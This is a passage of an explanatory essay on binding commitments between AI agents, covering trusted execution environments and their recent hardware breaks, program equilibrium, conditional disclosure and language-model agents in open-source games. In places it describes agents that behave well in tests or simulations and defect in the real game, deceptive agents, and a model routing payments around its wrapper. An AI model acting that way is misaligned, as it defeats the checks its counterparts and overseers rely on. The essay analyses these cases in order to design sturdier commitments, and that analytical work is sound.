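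Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on them. If a conspiracy of three were no more likely to be detected than three separate breaches, the chance of detection would be 1.5% and the limit would be about $340 million. The penalty matters even more. A cloud company might lose billions of dollars in business, but the thief could be one of its technicians. If three technicians at different providers could each break in, and each stood to lose $5 million, the limit would be under $700,000 even with the higher detection rate.

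An inventor may still be wise to use a leaky TEE. In the earlier example, she earns $70,000 if the TEE stays secure, nothing if the investor steals the whole idea, and $40,000 if she stays away, so taking part is worthwhile if the risk of theft is below about 43%. Inventors who can earn more alone need more secure hardware. If she could earn $90,000 alone, the deal would bring her $95,000 if the TEE stayed secure, and it would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 5%.

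### When the agents get the price wrong

The agents may also fail. Stephenson and colleagues consider an investor's agent that misses the correct price by a random amount. If it offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses, so half of all deals fall through. If it offers too much, the budget limits the loss.

Suppose inventions are equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $100,000, and the correct price is 60% of the value. The investor sets a budget of $60,000, the correct price for the best possible invention. With this budget, he avoids losing money on average as long as his agent's errors range no more than $60,000 either way, compared with $40,000 without it.

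A budget protects the investor much less when the invention is worth little. If it is worth $20,000, the correct price is $12,000, but the agent could still pay $60,000. The calculation also assumes that errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but a persuasive agent on the other side could push them all upwards. An investor whose agent always spent the full $60,000 would lose $10,000 on average, because the average invention is worth $50,000. He would need either a lower budget, which would rule out some of the best deals, or an agent that is harder to persuade.

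### Choosing to forget

Schlegel and Sun study forgetting more generally, using an imaginary pill. Whoever takes it loses certain memories but remembers taking it, and the other players see this happen.

In game theory, a history is the sequence of moves so far, and an information set is a group of histories that a player cannot tell apart when her turn comes. Theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Taking the pill merges information sets. A player who has seen whether her opponent went left or right has two information sets and can respond differently to each. After taking the pill she has only one, so she must respond to both moves in the same way, and nothing later in the game can restore the distinction. The pill works by changing what the others expect her to do, not by changing anyone's payoffs directly, so it would be useless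 if she took it in secret.

In one application, a shop sells the same customer one item a day for two days. The most he would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers him, buying on the first day reveals that he values the item highly, and the shop will raise the price. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, it charges 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he did not. A customer who values the item at 0.5 refuses to pay 0.3 on the first day, because waiting keeps the second day's price at 0.3. Only customers who value the item at 0.6 or more buy on both days, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 per customer.

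If the shop forgets the customer overnight, he has no reason to hide anything from it. The shop charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average, which is more than it earns if it remembers him. The customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25. Forgetting can help the other party, as when an investor forgets an invention he did not buy, but here it helps only the shop.

In another example, a buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a rug and offers $4,000. The seller would accept as little as $2,000 but asks for $10,000. Each suspects that the other may never give in, so each pretends to be stubborn and waits. The delay is so wasteful that the buyer can expect to gain only $2,000, the same as if he had paid the asking price immediately.

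The buyer then takes a pill that keeps him from remembering how long he has been haggling, so the seller can't make him more convinced that she is stubborn by waiting. A reasonable seller sees this and accepts $4,000, so the buyer gains $8,000. If she is stubborn, they never trade. On these numbers, the pill is worth taking if the chance of meeting a stubborn seller is below three quarters.

### Copies and other leaks

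Software forgets something only when every copy is deleted, and a TEE can attest only to the deletion of copies in its own memory. If the shop also keeps card receipts, the manager can still look up a customer after the pricing program has deleted his data. The secret must therefore enter the TEE without passing through anything that might store it. This is easier to arrange for an invention, which the inventor encrypts herself, than for the identity of a customer who walks past a camera.

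*Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) points out that the machine's owner can also stop or reset it at any time. If the owner can restart the program from a state saved before the deletion, the program has not really forgotten. To deal with this, cryptographers have designed one-time programs, which run once and then destroy their secrets. Schlegel and Sun note that practical versions depend on TEEs.

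Anything the program sends out can also reveal the secret. An investor could write his agent so that it refuses the deal after 37 minutes if the invention uses a certain chemical and after 38 if it does not. To prevent this, both sides can agree that every session will last exactly one hour and that a refusal will look the same whatever the reason. An inventor may also give away something valuable before the agents meet, just by announcing what her invention can do. Stephenson and colleagues observe that during the Second World War, just learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

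### Whether agents make use of the protection

The inventor gains nothing from a secure TEE if her agent refuses to talk. In an early trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances, language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when the rules promised to keep failed negotiations secret. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) suspected that the models did not recognise the protected setting, and designed an experiment to test this.

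Ten models each played an inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked them for the full technical details. There were four conditions. In one, the prompt said there was no TEE, and in another it said there was one. In the other two, the prompt said there was a TEE and required the model to check it with a tool, which reported success in one condition and failure in the other. Each model answered five times per condition for each of ten inventions, which produced 2,000 replies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing every proprietary detail. The table gives average scores for all ten models together and for five of them separately.

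| | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Told there is a TEE, check passes | Told there is a TEE, check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten models** | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
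| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

When the check failed, all ten models revealed less than when the prompt said there was no TEE. When it succeeded, seven models revealed more than they had when the TEE was only claimed, and three revealed less. On average, an unsupported claim raised the score by 0.142 and a successful check added only another 0.023, so someone who lies about having a TEE would get most of the benefit.

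The drop for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash after a successful check is odd, and distrust may not explain it. At least half of their replies in that situation revealed nothing. Perhaps using a tool led them to report the result and stop, or to ask about terms first. The experiment did not include a comparison with an unrelated tool, which would have helped settle this.

A low score can also reflect a defensible choice. The prompt told the agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, and mentioned that real TEEs are imperfect, so an agent could reasonably hold something back in its first reply. Bottazzi and Park treat greater disclosure as a sign of greater confidence in the environment, but acknowledge that the relationship may be more complicated for some models.

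No TEE was running during the experiment, and the tool's reports were invented. This does not invalidate the results, because a model cannot inspect its machine and has only the text it receives to go on. But it does mean an agent is the wrong party to check the attestation, since a dishonest host could give it the same invented report. The inventor's own software should verify the attestation before the invention leaves her computer. She can then tell her agent that the check has passed and that it should disclose everything, which leaves much less to the agent's judgement.

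### Which guarantees have fallen

An attestation depends first on the chip's manufacturer. Designers of TEE systems generally assume that the manufacturer is honest, since a dishonest one could certify a chip that protects nothing. Until recently, most also disregarded attacks by people with physical access to the machine, because such attacks seemed to require unusual skill and resources. Since autumn 2025, several teams have shown that disregarding these attacks is unsafe.

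Two attacks from that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke the secrecy of Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE. Intel confirms that both can expose the keys that sign attestations. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM can also alter protected data on Intel machines and, on AMD machines, plant a backdoor in a protected program without raising suspicion. TEE.fail, which works on newer machines, followed at the end of October. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it defeats the latest protections from all three main chipmakers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

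All three attacks require physical access, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestations. Anyone with the secret can forge a report that the chip is running fully updated firmware, so B can no longer rule out old flaws by checking the version number.

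A stolen signing key does more damage than one leaked secret, because A can use it to sign a report for a program that never ran in a TEE, and all of B's checks will pass. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A could present a forged attestation for the program that only signs "cooperate", keep both keys, and sign whatever it likes.

The manufacturers replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws, and it kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. A setting on Intel's two latest generations of server chips gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects both generations.

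The researchers behind Battering RAM told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness it exploits. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt their memory, which only new hardware can change.

This is a serious problem for commitments between agents, because the person with physical access is often the one the device is supposed to bind. A cloud customer who fears hackers may be satisfied with a TEE in a guarded building, but B wants protection from A's owner, who may keep the machine in his own office. An attestation from that machine now gives B little reason to trust the owner with anything valuable.

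The obvious remedy is to run the program in a data centre that neither side controls. *TEE Anchor* describes such sites as more resistant to physical attack, and Intel advises anyone relying on a TEE to find out who has physical control of it. The machine's owner can help by showing its certificates during attestation. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding such a "proof of cloud" to their own scheme. B then has to trust the data centre's operator and staff, much as parties to an escrow have to trust whoever holds the money.

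An investor who secretly copies an invention before the TEE deletes it can wait a year and claim to have thought of it himself. A stolen deposit shows up in the accounts, but the inventor may never discover that her idea was copied, and even if she does, she cannot make the investor forget it. A reputable data centre is probably enough protection for an idea worth $50,000, since its operator has far more to lose than that. If the idea is worth hundreds of millions, she would do better to divide the secret among several operators or show only part of it.

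## Programs that read one another

B can use attestation to learn which program A's machine is running. B's program can then take A's program as an input and choose its move based on it, and A's program can do the same with B's. This gives the promise "I will cooperate if you will" an exact meaning.

Such promises can be circular when stated in ordinary language. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007), in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, imagine two retailers who each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies them. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making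 each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than the resulting move. A retailer's advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might run.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studies program games, in which each player submits a program in an agreed language without seeing the other's. A computer then gives each program the text of the other, runs both and carries out the moves they return. The players cannot change their programs after submitting them.

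A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the moves are programs, so neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Tennenholtz took the underlying idea from John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Preston McAfee had a similar idea in 1984, as did Howard in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2011), credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

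Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if B submits a program that always defects, A gets at most 1 whatever it submits. But the program game also has equilibria in which both players cooperate, and researchers have found three main ways to write programs that achieve this.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the texts of the two players' programs. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If A submits anything else, the texts differ, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. So neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and nobody fines a defector.

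The equilibrium is also fragile. If A's programmer leaves an extra space at the end of a line or uses a different variable name, the texts no longer match and both players get 1. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is easy for two copies of the same product and hard for agents built by different companies. Because the program compares only the text, it also defects against a differently written program that would cooperate.

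### Cooperating after finding a proof

Bárász and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version with a limited search, which they called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches every proof up to some length k, in a formal system that proves only true statements. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

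A false statement has no proof, so the search fails against a program that always defects, and both players get 1. The search succeeds against a program that always cooperates, and both get 3. DupocBot never gets 0, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They can do so despite the apparent circularity because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P.

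Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a short enough proof, each program would have a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both searches find the proof, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then P is true." Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove what S asserts. It can also prove that S has a proof, since checking a proof is only a calculation. From these two results, it can prove P. Since P is true if it has a proof, P is true. So if S has a proof, then P is true. That is what S asserts, so this reasoning has proved S. S therefore has a proof, and P follows. Critch and colleagues rely on a version of the theorem that accounts for the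 length of each step, which is why k has to be large.

Two differently worded versions of DupocBot can still cooperate if each can prove what it needs about the other. The main difficulty is the search for these proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer could finish the search in principle but not in practice. They therefore proved theorems about what the programs would do instead of running them. Their machine-checked proofs take up about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by language-model agents over two months. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) warns that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the other program's output when that program is a large neural network.

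The outcome also depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when it meets DupocBot with the same search limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's text produces the other program. The same swap turns any proof that one program seeks into an equally long proof that the other seeks, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail, and the programs make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, although nobody designed DupocBot to exploit other programs.

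### Running the other program

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs the other player's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting move.

When two such programs meet, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. Each simulation has a chance e of cooperating outright, which stops the chain. Every program above it then copies that move, so both players cooperate. With e at 0.1, the chain has nine simulations on average. If e were zero, it would never end. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, but here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

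A program that always defects can exploit immediate cooperation. It gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4e on average. This is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating as long as e is below one half.

But A could also submit a program that cooperates with probability p. B's program then cooperates with probability q = e + (1 − e)p, either immediately or because the simulated copy of A cooperated. A's average payoff is

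1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)p − (1 − e)p².

At p = 1 this equals 3, whatever e is. A gains by lowering p slightly below 1 if the slope at that point, 1 − 3e, is negative, so e must be at most one third to prevent this. If e is 0.4, for example, a constant defector gets only 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02. If e is 0.1, neither kind of deviation raises A's payoff above 3.

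The calculation assumes that A's program cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game. If it can, perhaps because the simulation has no connection to A's bank, it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. B's program then always cooperates, and A gets 5.

A smaller e leaves less to exploit but makes the chain longer, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long running times as a drawback. The problem is worse with three players. Suppose each program simulates both of the others unless it cooperates immediately. With e at 0.1, each run has a 90% chance of starting two more, and the process has only a one in nine chance of ever finishing. If all the programs use the same random numbers, every simulation at a given depth can stop together, which solves this problem.

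Simulation works between programs written in different ways, and even between different types of program. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Oesterheld proves that his simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. If DupocBot finds a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DupocBot cooperates, and the simulating program copies it. Finding the proof therefore ensures that the simulating program does cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

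Programs with stricter conditions for cooperation may fail to cooperate with each other. Both DupocBot and the simulating program get 3 against a program that always cooperates, when they could get 5 by defecting. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One earlier solution, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector. Suppose PrudentBot requires the other program to defect against a constant defector at least 95% of the time. With e at 0.1, the simulating program does so only 90% of the time. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 1.4, while the simulating program gets 0.9. Both would have got 3 if PrudentBot's threshold had been low enough for the simulating program to meet.

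### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Program games can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for them. Players who choose their moves independently, at random if they like, can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others cannot stop him from getting. In the game used here, that minimum is 1. In his proof, all players submit the same program, which contains instructions for each player and punishes anyone whose program differs. The proof considers only one player deviating at a time, so it gives no protection against two players who switch programs together.

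In a paper published in its final form in 2010, Kalai and colleagues extended the result for two players to outcomes that need coordinated random choices. In their example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and nothing if it stays out. Taking turns would give each an average of 5, but they play only once. If each enters independently with the same probability, neither can average more than about 2.8.

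The two firms can instead share a coin toss. Each firm includes a random number between 0 and 1 in its commitment. The devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.6. If the result is below 0.5, the first firm enters; otherwise, the second does. Neither firm can control the result if both numbers stay sealed until both firms have committed, as with a jointly chosen seed for a program's random choices.

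The commitments are voluntary, since either firm can still choose a move in the ordinary way, but the outcome may be very unequal. Suppose both players' programs cooperate 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time A's cooperates while B's defects. A averages 1.2 and B averages 4.2. This is an equilibrium, because if A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The folk theorem therefore does not predict how the gains will be shared. If A and B each submit a program that gives its own side the larger share, the texts don't match and both get 1. They have to bargain over which program to use, much like Schelling's buyer and seller.

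Letting successful programs spread is one way to study which equilibrium a population would reach. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and worked out how each would play against the others. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They found three groups of equilibria: one with full cooperation, one with full defection, and one in which both players cooperated 61% of the time and received an average payoff of 1.5.

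When the more successful of the original eight programs became more common over time, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. This makes sense because DupocBot does as well as a constant defector when the two meet and much better when it meets another DupocBot. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players chose DupocBot at least one time in nine. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. A few matchups depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, and when Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, the figure for the original eight programs fell to 95.9%. A population of programs written by people who want to exploit one another might develop differently.

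### Revealing a secret on conditions

The players in these games know each other's payoffs. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider players who have secrets, using the example of two countries on the verge of war.

Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. Country 2 would win with probability 80% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so a strong Country 2 expects 70 from fighting and a weak one 20. Country 1 makes one offer. If it thinks the chance of a strong army is only 10%, it does best to offer 20, which a weak opponent accepts, while a strong one fights. Country 1 then averages 73, compared with 30 if it offered 70.

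A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength, but inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point, and Country 1 could then attack there by surprise. If Country 2 would lose another 30 in such an attack, inspection would leave it with 40 instead of the 70 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and the war takes place.

Conditional disclosure can prevent the war. Each country submits a program, and Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if Country 1's program is the agreed one, which offers 80 to a strong opponent and 20 to a weak one and never uses what the inspectors learn for a surprise attack. A strong Country 2 now gets 80 instead of 70. Country 1 gets 20 instead of the 10 it would have expected from the war, so its average rises to 74. This works because each side can read the other's program before either reveals its secret.

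DiGiovanni and Clifton show that players with such programs can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as they would be if punished. The punishment may work only if the punished player never learns the others' secrets, so programs that disclose unconditionally cannot support all these outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume that players cannot disclose false information about their secrets. Software alone cannot guarantee this, because a program may accurately report the contents of a file about the army even if the file is wrong.

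### When the code is only partly visible

An agent may be able to question another agent's program without reading it, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such partial information can be useless. Suppose A can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to B but makes whatever move A chooses, and B can do the same to A. Then the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if B tests A's program on a hundred sample cases, A can submit one that passes every test but defects when it detects the real game.

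Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations in which each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it was willing to cooperate with was above a threshold, which measured its caution. Transparency ranged from 0%, where the information revealed nothing about the opponent, to 100%, where it identified the opponent exactly. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium when the information was about how the other program behaves.

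| Certainty required before cooperating | Transparency needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

Programs that required 80% certainty always ended up defecting at 47% transparency, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 48%. When the information was about the program's text instead of its behaviour, 7% was enough for the least cautious programs in the table. These percentages apply to one small set of programs and payoffs, and the single sharp threshold disappears if the unsolved problem about proof lengths has the other answer. The safer conclusion is that more cautious agents need to see more of each other before they can cooperate.

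*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces readable text with adjustable numbers, which brings the model closer to neural networks. Each player sets one number, and raising it makes both players more likely to cooperate. For small changes from the starting point, where both cooperate half the time, the other player's chance of cooperating rises γ times as much as the player's own. With the payoffs used here, raising A's chance of cooperating by one percentage point lowers A's payoff by 0.015 points, while the same increase in B's chance raises A's payoff by 0.035. A selfish learner that adjusts its number in small steps therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

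This is only the direction of the first step, and a player might still gain from a larger change. It also takes γ as given, although in practice an agent might prefer not to respond to the other. Todorov and colleagues let some neural versions learn how strongly to respond. Versions that started with a strong response reached high payoffs, but those that started with none did not reliably learn to cooperate.

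### Language models as authors and readers

Language models can write and read programs, which makes program games easier to try out. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden and 84% when every name was replaced with a random string. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

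If a reader mistakes a defecting program for a cooperative one 12% of the time, a defector averages 1.48, far below the 3 it could get by cooperating. But this probably overstates how safe it is to rely on such readings. In the test, the reader had to predict how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates, which is easier than predicting how it treats another program that is reading it. Nobody had written the test programs to mislead a reader, either. However, o4-mini dates from 2025, and newer models may read code more accurately.

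In the second part of the study, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as here. It played up to ten matches, and after each one it saw the opponent's program and could rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not score substantially more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, both an honest population and a deceptive one were stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents instructed only to maximise their score took over.

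The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents turned to simple programs resembling tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. The results show that a language model can write a conditional program and revise it after reading an opponent's, but not that reading code made the agents cooperate, since repeated play can support cooperation on its own. A single-round version would test program equilibrium more directly, because the programs would have no past moves to respond to.

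### What people cannot do

People already make commitments that depend on other people's commitments. For example, a shop may promise to match any competitor's price, and each party to a contract binds itself on condition that the other does too. Duclaux and colleagues treat company bylaws and national constitutions as commitment devices of the same general kind as programs, because others can read them and adopt rules in response.

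Kalai and colleagues describe a human version of a program game. A divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. Both spouses hire flexible lawyers and each gets a payoff of 3, even though they meet only once and no court punishes defectors.

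However, the lawyers have to know each other's types, which they can't observe directly and must infer from past cases. The couple's single encounter therefore depends on the lawyers' many earlier ones. The client might also persuade a flexible lawyer to be aggressive in this one case. Bylaws have a similar weakness, because the text is public but the directors who interpret it have some discretion. Customers can read a shop's price promise, but its enforcement depends on courts or the shop's concern for its reputation.

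A program can be the entire decision rule, with no lawyer or director to interpret it. The other side can read it before acting, even if the two have never dealt with each other before and never will again. If one player submits a program that defects, the other player's program punishes it by defecting in the same round. No third party has to discover the breach or collect a fine, and the players don't have to lock up any money, however many partners they have.

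Each of these features has some human precedent, but a human arrangement that combines them all is hard to find. The closest is probably the honest face in Frank's and Gauthier's accounts, which also lets strangers judge a disposition in a single meeting. But a face gives much weaker evidence than a short program, and the person behind it can still change their mind. A program that nobody can change will also carry out a threatened punishment that hurts the punisher, when a person might back down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing a defector does not hurt the punisher, who gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, but in other games it can.

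All of this depends on each player running the program it shows. If A shows B the exact-copy program but runs one that always defects, B's program finds a match and cooperates, and A gets 5. In Tennenholtz's model, this cannot happen because one computer receives both programs and runs them as submitted. When each agent runs on its owner's machine, attested hardware or a proof of the computation has to provide that guarantee. The players no longer need an outsider to punish defection, but they may still have to trust a chipmaker or a data centre to show that A's move came from the program B read.

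## What a verified program leaves unbound

Suppose the hardware is sound and B knows exactly which program A's machine is running. It is tempting to conclude that A is bound to do whatever the program says. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Anyone who knows the program can predict what it will do.
2. No other program or person acts for A.
3. Only this program can use the key that signs A's moves.
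4. A's principal cannot replace the program, change it, starve it of resources or switch it off.

All four have to hold. For instance, if A's owner has kept a copy of the key, B gains nothing from reading the program.

### Weights that anyone can identify and nobody can read

B can read a short program, such as the exact-copy program, and predict what it will do. A language model is a program too, but a hash of its weights only lets B confirm which numbers it contains, not predict how it will act when the payoff for defecting is 50 instead of 5.

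Leskelä illustrates the gap with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. When she wrote, its workings were still mostly a mystery despite years of work on emulating them. Nor could anyone predict a salamander's next movement from a snapshot of its brain. People have vastly more neurons than either animal, so a large advantage in size does not guarantee understanding. Leskelä therefore doubts that agents could easily solve the problem by jointly building a much more powerful system to assess whether each of them is sincere. Such a system would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour, and running it might use more resources than the agents gained from trusting one another.

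The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because if B has the weights, it can run A's model thousands of times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a salamander. If the model never defects in 300 randomly chosen test games, B can be 95% confident that it defects in fewer than 1% of games like those. That is good enough when B can lose only 3 points, but it is much weaker evidence about a single game with far higher stakes, or about a model that can recognise a test.

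An agent's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model from an agent instance, which has its own user, tools, memory and history of interactions. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently. In Sajja and colleagues' catering experiment, adding an instruction not to be the first to break the contract sharply reduced breaches, with the weights unchanged. B therefore has to verify the agent's instructions, tools and memory as well, and the agent may still read something later that changes its behaviour.

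Leskelä suggests that advanced agents could redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others would trade with them more readily. In that case, early systems would be poor at making commitments, even if otherwise capable, and their successors would be better. She is less hopeful about dividing a mind into modules that others can inspect separately, because an agent could still use a trustworthy module for an underhanded purpose.

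### Binding a short program instead

A more practical answer is to leave the model unread and bind a wrapper program, a short piece of ordinary code between the model and the world. The model can propose any move, but the wrapper holds the signing key and signs only moves that its rule allows. B has to read the rule, which may be twenty lines long, but doesn't have to understand the model. Spending limits on shopping agents work similarly.

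This reduces flexibility. Suppose A and B exchange an hour of computing time every day, with the usual payoffs, and A's wrapper always delivers. On one day in twenty, A urgently needs its own machine, and delivering lowers its payoff by an extra 30. A then averages 3 − 30/20 = 1.5 a day, still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If delivering on an urgent day lowered A's payoff by more than an extra 40, A would be better off with no deal.

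A could add an exception for emergencies, but either the wrapper or the model has to decide what counts as one. The wrapper needs a precise test, which will miss any emergency that its author did not foresee. The model can declare an emergency whenever defecting is advantageous, so B again has to predict what the model will do.

An exit fee avoids this choice. Suppose the wrapper lets A skip a delivery by paying B 3. On an ordinary day, A gets 3 from delivering and 5 − 3 = 2 from skipping, so A delivers. On an urgent day, A skips and gets 2 instead of −27. B gets 3 either way, and A's average rises to 2.95. But the arrangement now works like a deposit, so anyone can get A to skip an ordinary day's delivery by paying A more than 1.

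A wrapper also needs a rule that code can check, which is easy for prices, recipients and deadlines but not for "bargain in good faith". Leskelä thinks simple automatic devices probably could not represent most interesting contracts. They can also respond badly to events their designers did not expect. In her example, unusual weather contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons.

A clever model can also work around its wrapper. If the wrapper allows payments only to ten approved suppliers, the model may find one that will pass the money on to somebody else.

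### Everyone else who can act for A

Suppose agent A promises not to bid against agent B to rent a machine for an hour, and proves that its program has no instruction for bidding. A's principal can still run a second copy of the model outside the verified program. He can also hire another company's agent or bid under another name. He may even have told a broker, before A made its promise, to place a bid later.

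Inspecting A's program would reveal none of this. Leskelä points out that even an agent with a perfectly readable mind may have secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspection. An agent can also fail to disclose processes it started earlier that now run without it. She thinks requiring agents to disclose everything relevant would be impossibly strict, because even a tiny difference between two agents' beliefs could matter.

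A can prove that a program exists by producing it, but to prove that no other program exists, A would have to let others inspect every computer its principal could use. A public ledger doesn't solve this problem because it lists every account but not who owns each one.

Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person such as a company. The link can stay confidential unless an authorised party needs it, for example in a lawsuit. If B can hold the company responsible for all its agents, running a second copy is a much less useful way around the promise. But the company can leave an agent unregistered or use a friend's. B then has to find the connection and prove it in court, so this remedy depends on much the same institutions as an ordinary contract.

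B can often avoid the problem by asking for a different promise. Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can submit only one signed move, so a thousand copies of A's model cannot add a second. A blockchain records one owner for each token, so B can check a promise not to sell a token by looking at one record. A promise not to bid is much harder to check because anyone might bid for A. B would do better to reserve the hour with the machine's owner than to collect promises from every possible rival.

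### Who else can use the key

Restricting the act to one key helps only if B knows who controls that key. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) challenge the usual assumption that each key, and so each account, belongs to one person or organisation. They built a wallet that keeps a key in protected hardware and attaches conditions to its use, a technique called key encumbrance. The owner can then secretly rent out or share an account without revealing the key.

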